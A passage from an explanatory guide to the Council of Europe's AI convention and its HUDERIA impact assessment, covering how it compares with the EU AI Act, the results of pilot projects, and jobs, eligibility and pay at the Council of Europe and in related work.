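| When | Ideally from design to retirement | Before first use, with updates if the details change |
| Consultation | Optional, with detailed guidance | Optional; the Act's preamble suggests it |
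| Who sees the result | Whoever the user chooses | The market surveillance authority, which the user must notify |
| If nobody does it | No consequence under HUDERIA itself | A breach of EU law, with penalties that depend on national rules |

The Article 27 duty was to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 27 does not require a city in the EU to assess a system like this one, although data protection law may require a separate assessment.

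Article 27 has limited legal force. The Act sets no maximum fine for breaching it, so each member state sets the penalty and decides whether, and how far, to fine public authorities. After notifying the authority, the city needs no one's approval. Even so, an official has to submit the assessment, and a regulator can see if it is missing.

Both assessments cover who is at risk, what harm they could suffer, how humans oversee the system and how people can complain. The Council of Europe designed HUDERIA to be compatible with the Act's assessment, so the city could reuse most of its work. HUDERIA goes further on whether to build the system at all and how to consult the people affected.

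### Has anyone tested it?

The CAI ran a pilot in June and early July 2024. According to Pak, seven states volunteered and five of them submitted an AI system for a trial assessment. The Council of Europe does not appear to have published the results, so it is unclear what the systems were, how long the assessments took or whether anyone changed a system because of them.

More is known about a pilot in Ukraine in 2024 and 2025, led by the Ministry of Digital Transformation. The law firm Juscutum helped launch it with a series of webinars and workshops, which it announced in *Responsible AI* in September 2024. Each company worked with a mentor who had legal expertise. In *From Treaty to Practice*, Leslie and Klymchuk list six kinds of product, including a video analytics platform, a fitness app, a career-planning tool and software that fills in doctors' reports.

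Participants wanted basic training in human rights and a tool for checking compliance with the AI Act at the same time. They also asked for more concrete examples of how severe a risk is for different groups, which suggests that the companies struggled to judge severity, a task HUDERIA leaves to its users. The COBRA resources approved since then help a little. They give examples of how many people a system can affect, from a small charity's chatbot to an identity system covering more than 50 million people, but they do not give a scale for severity.

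Leslie and Klymchuk call the pilot successful and a "blueprint" for putting the convention into practice. Leslie helped to design HUDERIA and Klymchuk advises the Ukrainian government, so both have a stake in the pilot's success. Their account describes the process and the feedback but includes no completed assessment, no count of harms found and no comparison with companies that did not use the method. It is good evidence that companies can work through HUDERIA with a mentor's help, but it does little to show that doing so makes their products safer.

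In August 2025, Ukraine added HUDERIA to the services of its AI sandbox, a supervised programme for testing new products. A follow-on project is meant to produce simpler assessment tools, document templates and a prototype that uses AI to help with evaluations. The Council of Europe's *Ukraine Sandbox for AI and Blockchain Startups* page describes this project as the first large-scale national application of the method, but it has not yet reported results. An online tool for HUDERIA itself was still under discussion in February 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026).

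## What work is there, and how does it compare with work on the EU AI Act?

Very few jobs deal only with the convention. One division of the Council of Europe works on it, and that division also handles data protection. Most of the people who wrote the treaty or built HUDERIA had jobs in ministries, universities, research institutes or campaign groups, and such jobs are still the usual route into this work. Work on the AI Act offers more jobs and much more power over companies, but EU institutions generally hire only EU citizens, while the Council of Europe hires from all 46 of its member states.

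### The secretariat in Strasbourg

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection Division organises CDNET's meetings, runs projects with governments and promotes the convention. In April 2026 the Council of Europe (2026) advertised for a head of the division. Besides managing staff and raising money, the new head would press for ratifications in Europe and beyond, and develop the convention's rules of procedure and monitoring method. The Parties will have to adopt those rules, but they will probably work from the secretariat's draft, so this is one of the few posts where one person could still shape how the treaty works.

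Applicants needed seven years' experience in intergovernmental work and capacity building, including at least two spent mainly on applying AI or data protection standards. Experience in AI safety research alone would not have been enough. Applicants also needed a relevant degree, preferably in law, political science or social sciences, excellent English, and basic French or the ability to learn it on the job. The advertisement listed no technical skills.

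The post was at grade A4, which starts at €9,024 a month in France after social security and pension contributions, according to the Council of Europe's *Salaries by grade and country* (2026). Staff pay no national income tax on their salaries in member states. Vacancies at this level are rare. The organisation had about 3,000 staff in 2025, according to its *Call for candidates* for another post, and AI is a small part of its work.

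The Council of Europe's *What we offer* and *How to apply?* pages describe the main ways to work there. Applicants for the posts below must be citizens of a member state, and most jobs require very good English or French.

| Route | Who can apply | Length | Pay in Strasbourg |
|---|---|---|---|
| International recruitment | Depends on the post | Fixed-term for up to four years, then possibly permanent | From €4,925 net a month at grade A1, or €6,294 at A2 |
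| Junior Professionals Programme | People under 35 with a master's-level degree and at most two years' relevant experience | Up to four years | €3,654 net a month |
| Secondment | Officials with three years' experience and their government's support | Four months to two years, extendable to three | Salary from home, often with an allowance |
| Traineeship | Graduates with at least three years of university study | Six months | About €1,320 gross a month |

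The junior programme gives no right to internal transfer or promotion, so a junior professional who wants to stay has to win an external competition. Seconded officials keep their normal salary and receive a monthly allowance, which in 2026 is €6,409.50 for the first two months and at least €3,204.75 after that. They may not take instructions from their own government while in Strasbourg.

The Council of Europe has also advertised secondments involving AI outside its AI division. One was for a programme manager in the education unit that runs its work on AI in schools. For another, it sought candidates with experience of children's rights in connection with digital technologies, including AI.

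The Council of Europe (2026) offered about 80 traineeships across the organisation for 2026–27. Applicants name two teams they would like to join. The Council of Europe says trainees in the directorate general that contains the AI division do research, help draft reports and standards, and prepare meetings. This gives them useful experience of how a treaty body works, but little say over its decisions.

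### Ministries and national delegations

Governments settled the convention's wording, so their delegates had the most direct influence on it. Some delegates came from outside foreign ministries. Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025), a record of a panel discussion, introduces Jasper Finke, a legal officer at Germany's justice ministry who led the German delegation, and Jordi Ascensi-Sala, head of technology at Andorra Research and Innovation, who led Andorra's. A small country has fewer AI specialists to choose from, so a technologist there probably has a better chance of leading a delegation than one in Germany.

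A delegate agrees a position with colleagues at home, defends it in Strasbourg and decides which compromises to recommend. Finke, speaking in a personal capacity, said the negotiators had only about a year and a half and that people should judge the text with that in mind. The job suits someone who can accept imperfect wording because forty other governments can agree to it. Each government picks its own delegates, so there is no common entry requirement.

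The negotiation is over, and much of the work has moved to ratification. Officials compare the treaty with their country's laws, decide what has to change, draft a bill and take it through parliament. Swiss officials are doing this now. Officials in Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom would have to do at least the comparison. There is no equivalent job in the German or French government, because the EU ratifies for its members.

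Officials from EU countries can still use CDNET to influence what happens next. Its second plenary, in October 2026, had 170 participants, in person and online. The Council of Europe reported that the plenary adopted two further parts of HUDERIA, on stakeholder engagement and on roles and responsibilities. A delegate who knows how public bodies buy and run software could have improved either part.

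### Observers and human rights bodies

Observer organisations employ lawyers and policy officers who read drafts, write comments and try to persuade delegations. The organisation holds the seat, so a junior employee of a small group can sit in the same plenary as ambassadors. Observers had limited influence on the text because they could not join the drafting group.

They may have more influence over how governments use the convention. At a 2026 event on AI procurement organised by the group Women at the Table, the Council of Europe's secretariat explained what the convention means for public purchasing. A city can require a HUDERIA assessment in its contracts with suppliers even if its national parliament has not ratified the convention.

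National human rights institutions and equality bodies advise governments, and many also handle complaints. A Party could choose one as its independent oversight body under the convention, which would give the staff a formal role in applying the treaty. These bodies mostly hire nationally, and people who understand both discrimination law and statistics should be valuable to them. The Council of Europe's *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026) announced a tool, which the organisation funded, for detecting algorithmic discrimination and finding redress. The EU's equivalent body, the Agency for Fundamental Rights, had representatives in the EU delegation during the negotiations, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report.

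### Researchers and consultants

The Alan Turing Institute, whose proposal became HUDERIA, had the clearest influence of any outside research group. But its scoring rule was dropped, which shows that researchers on this kind of commission can set a method's structure and vocabulary without controlling which parts are kept.

One smaller way to contribute is through the HUDERIA Platform, where experts and practitioners meet to discuss how to make the method usable. At its second session, in February 2026, the Council of Europe had them work on documentation, safeguards and grievance mechanisms as well as the COBRA questions. An engineer who has documented a real system may have more to offer on these practical problems than a professor of international law.

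HUDERIA Academies train people to use the method. The Council of Europe held one on health in Paris in September 2026, in cooperation with the OECD and with support from the Turing Institute, for 30 participants including policymakers and health professionals. An academy for local and regional authorities followed in November, with participants from 18 countries. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Local Authorities* page, this academy was meant to test the method on a high-priority local AI system and draw lessons for adapting it.

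Paid consultancy is easier to find in data protection than in AI. The Council of Europe is setting up a pool of up to 150 data protection and privacy experts for work until May 2030, and its call for tenders closes on 15 December 2026. It pays experts in the pool only for the assignments it gives them. The AI division also handles data protection, so this work is a sensible way to become known to it.

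### Company policy staff

Industry representatives were among the observers during the negotiations, and companies now have another way to engage with the Council of Europe. In October 2026 the Council and Microsoft signed a framework agreement to cooperate on promoting human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). Daws (2026) reported in *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement* that the agreement was signed in Strasbourg and concerns AI and responsible technological development.

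Companies cannot join the convention, so the agreement does not make Microsoft a Party. Its value for someone in Microsoft's policy team is access to HUDERIA's developers, who need to know which assessment questions the company's engineers can answer and which documents they can hand over. Company staff can tell them. The risk is that a large supplier helps to shape the questions its own customers will ask about its products. A policy officer who wants strict assessments may also find that Microsoft does not want them.

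### How does work on the AI Act compare?

The AI Act has created work in four main places. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. National authorities check most other AI systems. European standards bodies write the technical standards that companies can follow to show they comply, and companies employ people to handle compliance.

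| | Convention | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | One division in Strasbourg; part of some officials' jobs elsewhere | The AI Office, authorities in 27 countries, and company compliance teams |
| Eligibility | Citizens of 46 states for most Strasbourg posts | Usually EU citizens in EU institutions; varies elsewhere |
| Technical content | Low in treaty work, higher in HUDERIA | High in model evaluation and standards |
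| Power over companies | Only through national law | Demands for information, model evaluations and fines |
| Reach beyond the EU | Any state that joins | Any company that sells AI systems or models in the EU |

There are far more jobs working on the EU AI Act than on the Convention, although nobody appears to have counted every post on either. When the Commission launched the AI Office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists. Each EU country must also have at least one authority that supervises the market and one that oversees the bodies certifying AI systems. The Act applies to foreign companies too, so there are compliance jobs in London, Toronto and San Francisco.

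Nationality could settle the choice between the two. A British, Swiss, Turkish or Ukrainian citizen without an EU passport can apply for a permanent career at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg but not, as a rule, at the Commission. A British engineer can still help write standards for the AI Act, because the national standards bodies of the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Türkiye can send experts to the European committees. Much of this standards work is unpaid unless an employer covers the time.

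Pay is harder to compare. Heads of unit in the Commission hold grades 9 to 14, and EUR-Lex's *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions* (2025) gives starting basic salaries for those grades of €10,083 to €18,695 a month. Those figures are before EU tax and contributions, whereas the €9,024 for the Strasbourg post is after contributions. Many technology specialists at the AI Office also have temporary contracts on a lower pay scale. The Council of the EU, one of the two bodies that passed the AI Act, offered trainees €1,538 net a month in 2026, according to Eurodesk, which is clearly more than €1,320 gross.

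Work on the convention and work on the AI Act overlap inside the EU. Commission officials negotiated the convention for the EU and will probably write much of what the EU reports to the other Parties. An EU citizen who wants to influence the treaty might have more effect working in Brussels than in a junior post in Strasbourg.

### Reasons to choose the treaty, and reasons not to

There seem to be no published data on what happens to people who start in either field, so the arguments here rest on what the jobs involve.

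One attraction of this work is that few people know the convention, HUDERIA and the Strasbourg court's case law well, so someone who learns all three could quickly become useful to a ministry. But a government only needs a ratification expert if it plans to ratify, and at present most signatories have no plan to do so.

Work on the convention also brings contact with countries that the AI Act reaches only through their companies. Canada, Japan and Uruguay have signed the convention and would sit in the Conference of the Parties if they ratified it. The advertised head of division would represent the Council of Europe in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and at several other international forums. Any later AI treaty would need people who can draft compromise text, run a committee and design a reporting system. Learning these skills seems the best argument for the treaty route, though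 it depends on governments negotiating such a treaty.

Slow ratification weakens the case for working on the convention. Until it enters into force, there is no Conference of the Parties to serve and no national reports to examine. Someone who joins now may spend years encouraging governments to ratify. That can matter a great deal if a few ratifications depend on it, but it is frustrating for someone who wants to see companies change their behaviour.

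The treaty is a poor fit for someone mainly worried about catastrophic risks from the most capable models. It contains no duties specific to frontier models, although the Council of Europe says its negotiators drew on the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. The AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A person with that priority and an EU passport is usually better off trying the AI Office first. Someone more concerned with welfare algorithms, policing or discrimination has a much stronger reason to work on the convention.

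If ratification of the Convention stalls, a person who has carried out a few HUDERIA assessments can still move to AI Act work, offering much the same skill to a bank, a city or a regulator.

### First steps

A law student from a member state should prepare for the next Council of Europe traineeship call before it opens. The last one opened on 4 June 2026 and closed on 17 June, for an October start. Applicants need their first degree by the closing date. Nobody can do a second traineeship there, so it may be worth waiting for a place on a team working on AI or data protection. The next step is the junior programme, which is open only to graduates who have no more than two years' relevant experience when they apply. EEAS's *Funded traineeship for young graduates at the EU Delegation* describes another option in Strasbourg, where trainees spend up to six months in 2026 following the Committee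 of Ministers and expert groups and writing summaries of their meetings.

The student can start a writing sample now. A good one would take a signatory that has not ratified, such as Norway, and work out which of its laws already meet Articles 14 to 16 and which do not. Officials preparing ratification have to answer the same question.

A useful project for a technical researcher would be to assess a real system with HUDERIA and publish the full assessment, including the rule used to turn the ratings into a risk level, because few public examples exist. Two researchers could assess the same system separately and report where they disagreed, which would show how far the result depends on the assessor. The researcher can then send the work to the AI division and ask about the next Platform or Academy. Those with a background in privacy can also apply to the expert pool before 15 December. The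 AI Office or a standards committee would better suit a researcher who prefers testing models to questioning caseworkers.

A civil servant should first find out which ministry represents their country in CDNET and offer to comment on its papers. Civil servants with three years in a suitable grade can apply for secondment. The application goes to their country's Permanent Representation in Strasbourg, which has ten working days to approve it, so it makes sense to speak to the diplomats there beforehand. Local officials can apply to the academies. The Council of Europe took applications for the November 2026 session until 15 July.

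People from outside Europe cannot apply for the traineeship or international posts unless they also hold a member state's citizenship. The Council of Europe makes an exception for staff it recruits locally in non-member states, but they must already be in the host country. Another possibility is consultancy, such as the role the organisation advertised in early 2026 to help draft Fiji's data protection bill. According to DevelopmentAid's notice, applicants had to be citizens or residents of Fiji and have at least seven years' relevant experience.

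For most people outside Europe, their own government is a better place to start. Officials in Canada, Japan or Uruguay could work on ratification, and those in Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Mexico or Peru could argue for signing a treaty their country helped to write. A researcher or campaigner there can ask the responsible ministry whether it has compared the convention with national law, and offer to do so if it hasn't.
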